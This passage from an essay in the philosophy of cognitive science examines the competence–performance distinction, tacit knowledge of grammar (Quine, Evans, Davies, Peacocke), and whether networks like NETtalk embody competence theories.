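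The evidence that people behave like the device with the whole grammar is encouraging but mixed. According to Larkin and Burns, earlier researchers found that teaching people the structure of embedded sentences did not greatly improve comprehension, while written memory aids and time to rehearse helped somewhat. Craun and Freedle (1969), in *Observations With Self-Embedded Sentences Using Written Aids*, reported a much larger effect. Many readers who were given aids got perfect scores on complex embedded sentences, while those without aids scored close to the minimum. But the aids were other embedded sentences, built to help readers discover the structure, so they may have taught readers something as well as reducing the load on their memory.

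### Two uses of the word "competence"

In linguistics, competence is what a theory describes. Linguists take for granted that English speakers know English and ask what that knowledge consists of. Developmental and animal psychologists usually ask whether a creature has a capacity it has failed to show. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives one case in which researchers found a hidden capacity and another in which they looked for one without success.

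Babies drop their favourite toys. They might not know that unsupported objects fall, or they might have poor control of their hands. Psychologists separated these possibilities with a test that required no grasping. They measured how long infants looked at an object resting on a surface and at one floating in mid-air. The infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it had violated an expectation. Firestone concludes that they "knew about gravity all along". The looking times show at least that infants treat the two displays differently, but not what form the knowledge takes or how much else infants understand about falling.

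Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but this is weak evidence about their capacity for language because they may have the wrong vocal tract for English. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who grew up with human parents and children. Nim learned some signs and short phrases, but he had a far smaller vocabulary than children with similar experience and never acquired the rules for building complex clauses. Firestone says we can now more safely conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

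This negative conclusion is less secure than the positive one about infants. A creature that succeeds once a limit is removed must have had whatever the task requires, but one that still fails may be held back by another limit, such as poor attention or unsuitable teaching. Nim was also only one animal. Still, the result counted against the explanation that the vocal tract was the only obstacle.

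The two uses are easy to confuse, because a psychologist who finds a capacity may seem to have found the rules behind it. In an interview on chomsky.info, Chomsky distinguished cognitive systems, such as the language faculty, from the capacities they provide the basis for, although he added that he would ignore the difference for simplicity. Two children might have the same capacity to understand a sentence but different grammars supporting it.

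### Marr's reading of Chomsky

In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr called Chomsky's grammar "a true computational theory" because it specifies the correct structure of an English sentence and leaves open how anyone finds that structure. He thought this was roughly Chomsky's own distinction between competence and performance. He suggested that people mistook the grammar for an algorithm because its transformations, which are rules that convert one structure into another, look like steps in a computation. Terry Winograd, an artificial intelligence researcher, had objected that the grammar could not run in reverse, from a sentence back to its structure, and so could not work on a computer. Marr replied that finding an algorithm for the grammar was a separate task from formulating it.

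Many linguists accept this reading, and the introduction to a 2012 interview on chomsky.info says that Chomsky's analysis "more or less" fits Marr's framework. The fit is loose for performance, because the theory of performance includes an algorithm for analysing sentences but also things that are not part of any procedure for understanding a sentence, such as lapses of attention and, in Marr's example, stopping in the middle of an utterance.

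There is a larger difference between competence and Marr's computational level. Competence is a state of the speaker. According to a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language (2012), Chomsky's answer to what speakers know is that each has a certain language, acquired through growth and experience. Marr's computational level also includes the reason why the function suits the task. For a cash register, that reason is the rules of shopping, which would hold even if nobody had built one.

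Linguists have no equivalent of the rules of shopping, which Marr used to explain why a cash register adds. A post on Faculty of Language (2016) contrasts linguists with Marr, who could use existing theories of arithmetic and optics, while linguists have to work out the function itself. Another post on Faculty of Language argues that speakers could not produce and understand unlimited new sentences without a function that links sounds to meanings over an unlimited range. This explains why speakers need some such function, but not why English speakers have the one they do. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the clause and serves its speakers equally well. A grammar of English therefore answers Marr's "what" question more fully than his "why" question. Chomsky also asks why a child who hears English acquires this grammar and not another, which is a question about how the knowledge arises.

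### Do the limits belong to the competence?

Some linguists thought, contrary to Chomsky, that the limit on embedding was part of grammar rather than performance. *From central embedding to empirical linguistics* (Sampson, 1996) describes Peter Reich's 1969 argument that the language itself permits exactly one level of centre-embedding. Reich and a colleague later wrote that one could count the attested examples of multiple embedding in English "on the thumbs of one hand". If multiple embedding is that rare, a rule of grammar would be a natural explanation.

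Sampson had accepted that such sentences did not occur until Anne De Roeck asked him, at a seminar he gave on the subject, whether he didn't find that "sentences that people you know produce are easier to understand". He was well into his answer before he realised that her question was itself an example, with the same arrangement of nouns and verbs as the sentence about the wall, the tapestry and the curator. He began to notice others in print, including a 1961 tabloid article about "a widow, whose pension, for which her husband paid, is wiped out". During one month in 1993 he recorded seven, which he estimated as one in every 250,000 to 500,000 words he read.

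These examples refute a grammar that allows only one level. They also show that a fixed limit on the number of levels is too crude an account of performance, because De Roeck's question is easy and the sentence about the wall is not. Larkin and Burns's students could pair six digits much better than six words, so the load depends on what people have to remember as well as on how many items there are. De Roeck's question may be easy partly because "people" and "you" are easier to keep in mind than "the tapestry" and "the curator". Sampson drew a different lesson, that linguists had trusted their intuitions too much and should look at real texts.

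A more philosophical version of the objection is that brains are finite. No one can understand a sentence with a million embeddings, so it may seem wrong to credit anyone with a grammar that generates it. Miller and Chomsky replied that a person can know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to do many sums mentally, and we don't conclude that the person knows a smaller kind of arithmetic. Their reply assumes that people's rules are separate from the memory used to apply them, so that the memory could grow while the rules stayed the same. That assumption could be false for some other systems even if it is true of people.

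The boundary between competence and performance can also move as theories improve. Marr mentioned the possibility that some rather arbitrary restrictions in Chomsky's grammar resulted from weaknesses in the machinery that analyses sentences. If he was right, linguists had written a limit on performance into their theory of competence, the opposite of the mistake Reich attributed to them.

### Performance factors that shape what people learn

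Overmark argues in *Competence and performance revised* (2025) that performance factors can sometimes change the underlying competence, whereas psychologists often assume that such factors only hide the competence. His example is children's understanding of other people's minds, which depends partly on how well they work out what speakers mean. A child who misunderstands a question may give the wrong answer despite knowing the right one. But a child who regularly misunderstands what people say also misses chances to learn what they think, and so may come to understand minds differently.

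Overmark therefore separates synchronic factors, which affect whether a child can show a competence at a given time, from diachronic factors, which affect how the competence develops. The same factor can be both. Removing a misleading question may reveal what a four-year-old knows now, but not what the child would have known after two years of understanding such questions better. The argument is consistent with Chomsky's definitions, since what someone knows at a given moment still differs from what that person does. But it implies that a theory of how competence develops must take performance into account.

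### When is an appeal to performance testable?

The most serious objection to the distinction is that it can protect a theory from any counterexample. A linguist can blame memory when people reject a sentence that a grammar allows, and a psychologist can blame the test when a child fails it. Chomsky's view of the evidence adds to this worry, because he doubted that anyone would find a test that settles whether a sentence is grammatical, and held that linguists must check any proposed test against speakers' intuitions in clear cases.

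Research on the false-belief task shows how this can happen. In a typical version, a child watches someone put away an object and leave the room. The object is then moved, and the child has to say where the person will look for it. Children under four usually fail. Psychologists who believe that even these children understand beliefs have attributed the failures to the task's demands on self-control and related abilities. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, argues that this explanation cannot account for evidence that social and linguistic experience also affects when children pass. He proposes that young children misunderstand what the task is about because they have had too little experience of talk about beliefs. Evidence could therefore count against the original explanation, but Westra replaced it with another performance factor and kept the claim about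 competence. A critic could fairly ask how many such replacements to allow.

The claim that a failure reflects performance rather than competence is testable if it specifies a limit that researchers can measure independently of the disputed competence, and if removing that limit should restore the behaviour. The removal must not also teach the missing knowledge. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) came close to this standard in a study of true-belief tasks, in which a person sees an object move and so knows where it is. Children who passed false-belief tasks tended to fail these apparently easier ones, which led some psychologists to suspect that the children did not really understand belief. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy found the same failures even on versions where those psychologists' theories predicted no difficulty. The failures disappeared when the researchers removed features of the task that might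 mislead children about what the experimenter was asking.

By this standard, Chomsky's explanation of centre-embedding does well on measurement, because Larkin and Burns found a similar limit in lists that have no grammar. It does less well on removal, because the most effective aids may also have taught readers the structure. A cleaner experiment would help people store more words without giving them new information about how to arrange them. Researchers who test language models on nested sentences also have to distinguish helping the model from teaching it the structure.

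## What makes a competence theory true of a system

Chomsky holds that a speaker's knowledge of grammar is largely tacit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, such knowledge is mostly or wholly inaccessible to consciousness. More generally, tacit knowledge is information that shapes a system's behaviour even though the system cannot state it and may not store it as a sentence or rule.

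Such knowledge is hard to distinguish from mere conformity to a rule. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, contrasts a falling stone, which obeys the law of gravity without knowing it, with a cook who follows a memorised recipe. Many skills lie between the two. To stay upright, a cyclist has to turn the handlebars so that the curve of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed, but few cyclists could state that rule. De Sousa also borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer that slows down badly once about 35 people are using it. The number 35 describes the machine correctly, but nobody can find it in memory and change it to 60, because the machine doesn't store it anywhere. A speaker's grammar might be stored, as the cook's recipe is, or it might only describe what the speaker does, as the number 35 describes the computer.

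### Quine's challenge

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books, one modelled on Latin grammar and the other on a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Suppose that both books allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. The boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Native speakers, who studied neither, are the difficult case:

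1. Two different grammars can generate exactly the same sentences.
2. A native speaker's judgements about which sentences are English fit both grammars equally well.
3. Neither grammar guides the native speaker as a textbook guides a pupil, because the speaker cannot state its rules.
4. Only fit or guidance of that sort could connect a speaker with one grammar and not the other.
5. So there is no fact about which grammar the speaker knows.

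Quine himself did not draw the conclusion. He allowed that an inquiry might convince him that one grammar is implicit in speakers' minds, but linguists would first have to explain what counts as evidence for it. That evidence would have to go beyond which strings of words people accept.

The phrase "the wall that the tapestry covered" illustrates the first premise. One grammar might join "the" to "wall" and then add the rest. Another might join "wall" to "that the tapestry covered" and then put "the" in front. If their other rules are suitable, the two grammars generate the same sentences but divide this phrase differently. Quine thought it useless to ask speakers which division is right, because linguists don't yet understand the question themselves.

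Quine argued that a claim about which grammar speakers have in mind matters only if there are rival grammars of comparable simplicity. This was his answer to the suggestion that speakers presumably share the simple grammar because any rival would be absurdly complicated. If that were true, linguists could just choose the simplest grammar that fits, and the claim about what speakers have in mind would add nothing.

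### Evans's hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered a way to reject the fourth premise in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out Evans's example. A language has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c*, ...) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H*, ...). Each of its 100 sentences joins one predicate to one name. Suppose *a* names John, *b* names Harry, *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". Two theories each give the meaning of every sentence.

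- The list theory has 100 axioms, one per sentence. By one axiom, *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. By another, *Fb* is true if and only if Harry is bald. Nothing connects the two.
- The word theory has 21 axioms. Ten give the bearer of each name and ten give the meaning of each predicate. The last is a rule of combination: a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the bearer of its name.

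The two theories agree on what all 100 sentences mean, so asking speakers for the meanings cannot show which theory is true of them. Evans proposed reading each theory as a claim about what causes a speaker's understanding. If the list theory is true of a speaker, 100 separate internal states underlie that understanding, one for each sentence. If the word theory is true, there are 20 states, one for each word. Understanding any sentence involves two of these states, and each state helps explain how the speaker understands ten sentences.

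Suppose that a speaker forgets *a*. On the word theory, the speaker has lost one state, and with it *Fa*, *Ga*, *Ha* and seven other sentences, but keeps the other 90. On the list theory, there is no state for *a*, so the speaker could lose those ten sentences only by losing ten separate states. If ten of the 100 states failed at random, the chance that the ten lost sentences would all share a word is about one in 866 billion.

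The theories also make different predictions about learning. A beginner could start with the ten sentences that contain *a* and the ten that contain *F*, 19 in all, since *Fa* is in both groups. Comparing the *F* sentences shows whom each name refers to, and comparing the *a* sentences shows what each predicate means. If the word theory is true, the beginner can then understand the other 81 sentences without having heard them. The theories also predict different results when a speaker finds out that *Fa* is about John's brother, not John.

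| Event | List theory | Word theory |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner learns the 19 sentences | Understands 19 | Understands all 100 |
| One internal state fails | Loses 1 sentence | Loses 10 sentences |
| The speaker finds out that *a* in *Fa* names someone else | Reinterprets 1 sentence | Reinterprets 10 sentences |

The last test needs care, because a person who had memorised a list might notice the pattern and work out the other nine changes deliberately. Still, these are differences in observable behaviour, which is what Quine asked for. The same kind of evidence separated the two adding machines, since one wrong entry spoiled a single sum in one machine and 199 in the other. Evans thought a good enough account of the brain would settle the matter. For Wright, evidence about learning and loss would instead determine which account of the brain to accept.

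Evans held that speakers tacitly know the axioms but do not believe them. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use that belief in many ways, such as avoiding the food, warning the family, poisoning an enemy or taking small doses to build up resistance. A rat that was once made sick by a food may seem to have the same belief, but its state only leads it to avoid the food. Tacit knowledge of an axiom is similarly limited, because speakers use it only to understand sentences that contain the word the axiom describes.

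Wright asks why anyone should then prefer the word theory to the list plus some notes about causes, such as "a single brain state contributes to understanding every sentence with *a*". The list with these notes would predict the same losses. But the notes would have to group the sentences by word, and to predict revisions they would also have to include the fact that the shared state carries the information that *a* names John. Notes that did both would be the word theory's axioms in another form.

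His other worry is that the word theory has 21 axioms, but Evans posits only 20 states, one for each word. Evans defines these states so that a speaker who has all of them already understands every combination of the words. The rule of combination therefore has no state of its own, although the theory can't derive the meaning of any sentence without it.

### Matching causes to derivations

Martin Davies (1987) developed Evans's idea into a general requirement: the causal structure of the system must mirror the structure of derivations in the theory. A derivation is the series of steps from the axioms to a result. For *Fa* it runs as follows:

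1. *a* names John.
2. *F* applies to whoever is bald.
3. *Fa* is true if and only if *F* applies to the bearer of *a*.
4. So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.

When several derivations use the same axiom, a single state should help explain all the corresponding abilities. The axioms for *a* and *F* each appear in ten derivations. The rule of combination appears in all 100, so a single state should contribute to understanding every sentence.

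This gives the twenty-first axiom something to explain. A rival theory could use only 20 axioms by building the rule into the axiom for each predicate, so that joining *F* to any name gives a sentence that is true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald. The two theories predict different effects of injury. If the 21-axiom theory is true, one injury could leave a speaker able to point to John on hearing *a*, and to pick out bald people on hearing *F*, but unable to understand any of the 100 sentences. No single loss could have that effect if the 20-axiom theory is true.

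Quine's two grammars would be harder to tell apart, because they may share most of their rules. They differ in whether an intermediate step in building "the wall that the tapestry covered" produces "the wall" or "wall that the tapestry covered". Davies's requirement implies that there is a fact about which of these a speaker's brain produces while understanding the phrase, but patterns of forgetting might not reveal it.

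In *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, Balcarras (2023) argues that causal requirements still allow too many grammars. He imagines a speaker, Floyd, whose grammar matches English except that every definite description of 100,000 words or more means "the cat". A second grammar is the same except that those descriptions mean "the mouse". Because nobody could use such a long phrase, and the two grammars have the same number of rules in the same arrangement, Floyd's brain has the right causal structure for both.

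A defender of Davies could reply that Floyd has a state that would lead to "the cat" and none that would lead to "the mouse". Balcarras argues that if this state gets its content only from its place in a network of causes, one can reinterpret the whole network to suit the second grammar. This gap is real but narrower than Quine's, because Floyd's two grammars share a structure, whereas the list theory and the word theory do not. Causal evidence can still show how many states a speaker has and how they combine, but what the states are about has to depend on something more, perhaps on their links with John and with bald people.

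### Peacocke's level 1.5

Peacocke (1986), in *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, placed theories that meet Davies's requirement at "level 1.5", between Marr's computational level (level 1) and his algorithmic level (level 2). Such a theory specifies the function a system computes and the information it uses to do so, but not the algorithm.

Four ways of adding 47 and 38 show the difference.

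| Method | Steps | Information it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Right to left | 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | Sums of single digits and the value of each column |
| Left to right | 4 + 3 = 7; 7 + 8 = 15, so raise the 7 to 8 and write 5 | Sums of single digits and the value of each column |
| Counting on | Start at 47 and count 38 more | The order of the numbers |
| Stored sums | Look up 47 + 38 | 10,000 complete sums |

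All four methods compute the same function, each with a different algorithm. They have only three descriptions at level 1.5, because the first two methods draw on the same information. A wrong entry for 7 + 8 would therefore cause errors in the same sums in both and leave the other two methods unaffected. Distinguishing right-to-left from left-to-right addition requires looking at the order of the steps, for example by interrupting them halfway. The right-to-left machine would have a 5 in the units column, and the left-to-right machine would have a 7 in the tens.

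Level 1.5 also avoids some of the uncertainty about when two programs use the same algorithm, because a small change in the order of steps needn't change the information a program draws on.

Kirsh (1983) defends a similar separation in *Representation and Rationality*, an Oxford thesis whose ideas he discussed with Evans. He argues that different parts of a system can use the same knowledge in different ways, so an account of what the system knows does not lead simply to an account of how it uses that knowledge. He thought Chomsky was wrong to match each piece of knowledge with a rule written in an inner language. A level 1.5 account does not require written rules; an adder, for example, could have the fact that 7 + 8 = 15 in its wiring.

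The information at level 1.5 also differs from Marr's "why". The rules of shopping explain why a cash register should add, but the register doesn't use them. In stereo vision the two can be the same, because Marr and Poggio's first network relies on the smoothness of surfaces, which also explains why its matches are correct.

### Hard cases

Some systems store the same information more than once. Suppose an adder has two copies of its table of single-digit sums, one for the units column and one for the tens. A fault in the units entry for 7 + 8 then spoils 100 sums instead of 199. Since no single state is responsible for all 199, Davies's requirement favours a theory with two axioms, one for each column. Suppose also that an engineer enters each fact once and the machine copies it to both tables. Correcting the fact at that stage changes all 199 sums, which supports a theory with one axiom.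 The two theories are compatible because the first describes how the machine runs and the second how it acquires its information.

Wright would accept such mismatches. He compares a theory of meaning to a program for homing pigeons. Theorists can work out without experiments what information would get a bird home, then investigate how real birds embody it. He sees no reason in advance why the program's axioms should match brain states one for one. This is sensible for copies, but it needs a limit. If any collection of states could embody any axiom, the list theory and the word theory would both be true of every speaker, and Quine's challenge would return. Wright says that the notion of embodying information urgently needs clarification.

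A spare copy causes a practical problem. If the adder uses a second table whenever the first one fails, disabling either one alone doesn't change its sums. An experimenter who disabled only one might wrongly conclude that the adder doesn't use a table, and would have to disable both to see that it does.

Other systems draw on the information only some of the time. A speaker of Evans's language might hear *Fa* so often that she remembers it whole and works out only the other 99 sentences. If she forgets *a*, she loses nine sentences instead of ten. The word theory is then true of her understanding of 99 sentences and false of one. The case is harder if she works sentences out when rested and guesses from context when tired. She may have the information on both occasions, but the theory can be tested only when she is using it, and its defenders must specify in advance the conditions under which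 she does.

The last difficulty is that a system's internal divisions may not match any available theory exactly. For example, disabling one state might remove eight of the ten sentences with *a* and three of the other 90. The word theory predicted the loss of all ten sentences with *a* and none of the others, while the list theory predicted the loss of only one of the 100. The word theory is closer, but it is false as it stands.

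There may be a better theory that nobody has written yet. Suppose that five of the people named belong to one family, and that the speaker stores the family separately from each person's place in it. Damage to the state that stores the family would then disrupt 50 sentences. No axiom of the word theory corresponds to that state, but a theory that analysed each name into a family and an individual would fit exactly. Alternatively, the system may have no sharp divisions, because each state contributes a little to many sentences. The word theory is then at best an approximation, and the counts of eight in ten and three in 90 measure how good it is.

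Trained neural networks often seem blurred in this way, since one hidden unit may help to process many different inputs. Davies denied that they could have tacit knowledge in his sense, but the philosopher Céline Budding argues that large language models can meet his conditions. Andy Clark's *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a view on which a competence theory captures an idealised part of a network's behaviour even though the network has no tacit knowledge of that theory. Researchers have since formalised the demand for matching causes as a relation called causal abstraction, which they can test by changing parts of a network.

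## Clark's competence models and the challenge from neural networks

By Davies's standard, a competence theory is true of a system only if the system's causal structure matches the structure of the theory's derivations. A network that learns from examples may not meet that standard, yet still behave almost exactly as the theory predicts. The philosopher Andy Clark asked what the theory explains in such a case.

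### More than a function, less than an algorithm

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, Clark defines a competence model as a description of the abstract structure of the solution to a problem. The model specifies much more than the function a system computes but leaves out the details of any particular algorithm. Its purpose is to pick out a class of algorithms by their shared properties, so that psychologists can use those properties in explanations.

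For example, a competence model of addition might specify that a system uses single-digit sums and column values. Like a description at Peacocke's level 1.5, it would fit both the right-to-left and the left-to-right adder but not the table of stored sums. A more detailed model might also specify the order in which the system adds the columns, so it would fit only one of the two adders.

According to Clark, classical cognitive scientists expect a system's processing to depend on knowledge of the competence theory. The knowledge may be explicit, as in a program that consults written rules, or tacit, as in an adder whose wiring encodes the fact that 7 + 8 = 15. Theorists can then work downwards, first formulating the competence theory, next looking for an algorithm that uses the information in it, and finally looking for the physical parts that run the algorithm. Philosophers call this order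 the classical cascade.

DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser of the 1980s, fits the classical pattern. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) explain in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* that it converted written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, by looking up common and irregular words in a table of about a million bits and applying pronunciation rules to the rest. Linguists had studied such rules extensively, so DECtalk's designers could start from a theory of the task.

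### A network that learned to pronounce English

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to do the same conversion without giving it any rules of English. It takes in seven letters at a time and outputs the phoneme for the middle one, then moves along by one letter. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries. The resulting 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. Most of the output units stand for features of articulation, such as voicing and vowel height. The network has 18,320 connections and an adjustable threshold for each unit, which makes 18,629 numbers to set in training.

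The training examples paired words with their pronunciations, letter by letter. For "phone", the right output is an *f* sound for the "p", silence for the "h", then *o*, *n* and silence for the "e". After each word, backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the error. At first the network produced one sound for all vowels and another for all consonants, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text, its speech was understandable.

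After 50 training passes through 1,024 words of a young child's conversation, NETtalk got 95% of phonemes right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it got 78%. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 most common English words and, with no further training, 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words.

The network could not have done this by storing the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated from the network's tolerance of damage that each weight needed only about 4 bits of precision. That gives the 80-unit version a capacity of about 80,000 bits, far less than the nearly 2,000,000 bits the dictionary takes up.

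To find out what the network had learned, Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the activity of its hidden units. About a fifth of them were highly active for any given input. One responded only to vowels, but most helped to represent several regularities at once. The researchers therefore looked at the whole layer, calculating the average activation of every hidden unit for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as *k*. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure then joined the most similar lists into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, until they formed a single tree.

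The tree's main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Among the vowels, correspondences with the same letter tended to group together, while consonants were closer together if they sounded alike. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the three trees differed only in some details.

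Some of this structure came from the experimenters. Their output code describes vowels by features such as height and consonants by features such as "stop" or "nasal", so the network learned from targets that already distinguished vowels from consonants. But the output code contains no letters, so it cannot explain why the vowels grouped by spelling. The analysis also used averages, which hide any difference between the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "actor". The analysis is better evidence of how the network broadly organises information than of the steps it takes to pronounce a word.

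### Explanation in reverse

DECtalk's designers needed a theory of pronunciation to build their machine. Sejnowski and Rosenberg instead trained a network on examples, using a learning rule and a way to code letters and sounds, and worked out what it was doing only after it had learned to pronounce text. Clark called this change in the order of research an explanatory inversion.

French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure*, similarly contrast Marr's analysis, which mostly runs from high-level abstractions down to hardware, with the approach of the network researchers of the 1980s. Those researchers held that higher levels of organisation arise from lower ones and are explained by them. French and Thomas add that some enthusiasts turned almost entirely from the computational level to the implementational one.

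NETtalk is a poor reason to go that far, because the similarity between the three networks appeared only in a description of groups of units. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, Clark argues more generally that a good higher-level description may group physically different mechanisms. On this view, a higher-level account of NETtalk is still necessary, but it comes at the end of the research.

The inversion was also only partial, because the researchers' theory of the task helped them both to design the network and to interpret it. They chose a seven-letter window partly because earlier work had measured how much the neighbouring letters reveal about a letter's pronunciation. They could not have drawn their tree without a list of letter-to-sound correspondences, which comes from the study of English spelling.

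The inversion is not unique to neural networks. Stich (1994) points out in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's later book *Associative Engines*, that symbol-manipulating programs have learned to recognise patterns since at least 1966. He cites comparisons in which they were about as accurate as networks and learned much faster. People who build such a program also don't know in advance what it will learn. But if it learns a symbolic rule, they can read that rule, whereas NETtalk's builders had to infer its regularities from 80 shifting activations.

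Stich also asks when a network begins to represent what it has learned. He agrees with Clark that random starting weights do not represent anything useful, but points out that the hidden activations change gradually during training, so it is unclear when representation begins or whether it comes in degrees. For example, NETtalk in its babbling stage could tell vowels from consonants but not one vowel from another, so a theory of English pronunciation described its behaviour only roughly at that stage, and better as training went on.

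### The Newtonian view

One response is that a competence theory can be an approximation. Clark calls this the Newtonian view and attributes it to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. Newton's laws predict the path of a billiard ball very accurately, although the ball consists of particles that obey quantum mechanics and nothing inside it stores or uses Newton's laws. Similarly, a theory made of rules may describe an idealised part of a network's behaviour even when the network has no explicit or tacit knowledge of the rules.

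Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, explains how this could happen. In a network, each connection acts as a soft constraint, a numerical pressure that others can outweigh. Together, many such constraints can produce behaviour that fits a hard rule, which allows no exceptions. The network's performance will still tend to depart from the rule in places, because the rule does not produce that performance.

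In English spelling, for example, the letter "c" is usually soft before "e", "i" or "y", as in "city", and hard elsewhere, as in "cat". NETtalk took longer to learn the soft "c", which was about half as common as the hard "c" in its training words, but eventually got it right every time. A much simpler network could decide between the two sounds by adding up numbers. It would start at −2, add 3 if the next letter is "e", "i" or "y", and adjust the total by up to 0.5 either way for the other letters. A total above zero would give a soft "c".

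| Word | Start | Next letter | Other letters | Total | After damage of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | −2 | +3 | +0.4 | 1.4 (soft) | 0.4 (soft) |
| cell | −2 | +3 | −0.4 | 0.6 (soft) | −0.4 (hard) |
| cat | −2 | 0 | +0.2 | −1.8 (hard) | −2.8 (hard) |

The undamaged network always follows the spelling rule, since the small adjustments can never change the result. After the damage, it pronounces "cell" as "kell" but still gets "city" right. The rule treats both words the same way, so it can't explain why the network gets only one of them wrong. The adjustments, which made no visible difference before the damage, explain why.

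This example also shows that it can be hard to deny that a network has tacit knowledge. If a single hidden unit responded to "e", "i" and "y" and supplied the 3 for every word, that unit would nearly meet Davies's requirement. The Newtonian view is more plausible when dozens of units each make a small contribution and also help with other letters, as most of NETtalk's did.

Smolensky's example is a network that answers questions about an electric circuit with two resistors in series. If the second resistance rises while the first resistance and the battery's voltage stay the same, the current falls, and so does the voltage across the first resistor. The network's connections favour combinations of changes that can occur together, but it contains no statement of Ohm's law. Its answers obey the law when the question is well posed and time is unlimited, but it settles on a compromise between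 its constraints when it has too little time or the question is inconsistent.

Chomsky also described competence by imagining ideal conditions, but extra memory in Miller and Chomsky's device lets it apply the grammar it already contains to longer sentences, whereas Smolensky's network, given extra time, produces behaviour that fits a law it does not contain. Smolensky directed his argument mainly at computer programs used as psychological models. He set aside formal grammars as a different kind of theory, and thought that much of linguistics had more in common with his approach than with those programs. He also conceded that it was hard to analyse networks for the high-level properties that a study of competence needs.

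### The rogue view

Clark contrasts the Newtonian view with a "rogue" one, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, does embody the competence theory. For instance, a reader might apply a memorised rule about "c" to an unfamiliar word but pronounce familiar words without it. Smolensky leaves some room for such cases. He notes that written rules let even inexperienced people do a task reliably, and he accepts that his theory must account for conscious rule-following. He expects networks to be able to do that too.

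The two views predict different patterns of success and failure. For comparison, the table also includes the simple case of the classical view, where one system applies the rules to everything.

| Test | Classical | Newtonian | Rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in one place | A rule fails for every case it covers | Scattered errors, mostly in cases that were already close | Regular cases fail and exceptions survive, or the reverse |
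| Inputs unlike the training examples | The rule still applies | Accuracy falls as inputs become stranger | The rule applies if its system takes over |
| Less time to respond | The procedure stops partway | Answers drift from the rule | One pattern of answers replaces another |

The past tense of English verbs became a test case. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland trained one network to produce both regular forms such as "walked" and irregular ones such as "went", with no separate rule for adding "-ed". The psychologist Steven Pinker defended a rival theory that has the form of a rogue model, with a network-like memory that holds the irregular forms and a rule that produces the regular ones.

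Evidence from brain damage seemed to support the view that separate systems handle regular and irregular verbs. In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues reported that patients with Parkinson's disease had more trouble with regular verbs, while patients with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular ones. Two years later, Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built a network with some units for the sounds of verbs and others for their meanings. Damage to the meaning units mainly impaired irregular verbs, and damage to the sound units mainly impaired the past tenses of invented verbs. Neither group of units contained a rule for "-ed". So when different kinds of damage impair different verbs, this shows that the system has parts with different jobs, but not that one part embodies the competence theory. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) looked back on the debate after 25 years and thought it unclear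 who had won.

Stronger evidence would come from altering part of the supposed rule system. The rogue view would have strong support if altering one state gave every regular verb a different ending, including verbs the system had never encountered, but left "went" and "sang" unchanged. If each regular verb needed its own alteration, the supposed rule would be only a summary. Nobody can make such precise changes in a patient's brain, but researchers can make them in an artificial network, where several procedures may coexist.

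### Can an idealised theory guide research on mechanisms?

The classical cascade assumes that a theory at the top level guides research at the levels below. Patricia Churchland and NETtalk's co-creator Terrence Sejnowski argued in the late 1980s that Marr had made his levels too independent. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so researchers need knowledge of the brain to find the one it uses, and that knowledge may show that they have misunderstood the task. Churchland and Sejnowski wanted research at different levels to develop together. The work on NETtalk fits this advice, because researchers drew on a theory of speech sounds to design its output code and then used the recordings to infer how the network used spelling.

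The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson proposed a more radical change in the 1990s. They kept three levels but replaced Marr's algorithmic level with a mathematical description of how a system's state changes over time. The top level covers changes from one mental state to another, and the bottom level is the physical system. They argued that the changes at the top may have too many exceptions for any set of rules about mental states to capture, even though the middle level is mathematically exact.

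A computer simulates such a network by running an algorithm. Horgan and Tienson can accept this while denying that the network follows rules of pronunciation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's simulator, written in C, contains instructions for handling weights and activations, but none that refer to vowels or the letter "c". Horgan and Tienson's proposal would be less attractive for a network in which researchers found an exact procedure for carrying digits, because a Marr-style algorithm would then explain more than a general description of the network's changing states.

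Bradley Franks raised a different objection to the cascade in 1995. He argued that a theory of competence is idealised, so the function it describes may not be one that any actual person computes. For example, a grammar that covers sentences with a million embeddings does not identify the function to look for in the brain of someone who cannot understand a sentence with three. Franks concluded that idealised theories could not constrain the lower levels as the cascade requires. Sarah Patterson replied in 1998 that he had misunderstood this kind of idealisation. A theory of grammar that leaves out memory limits, she argued, can still describe one real factor in an actual speaker's behaviour.

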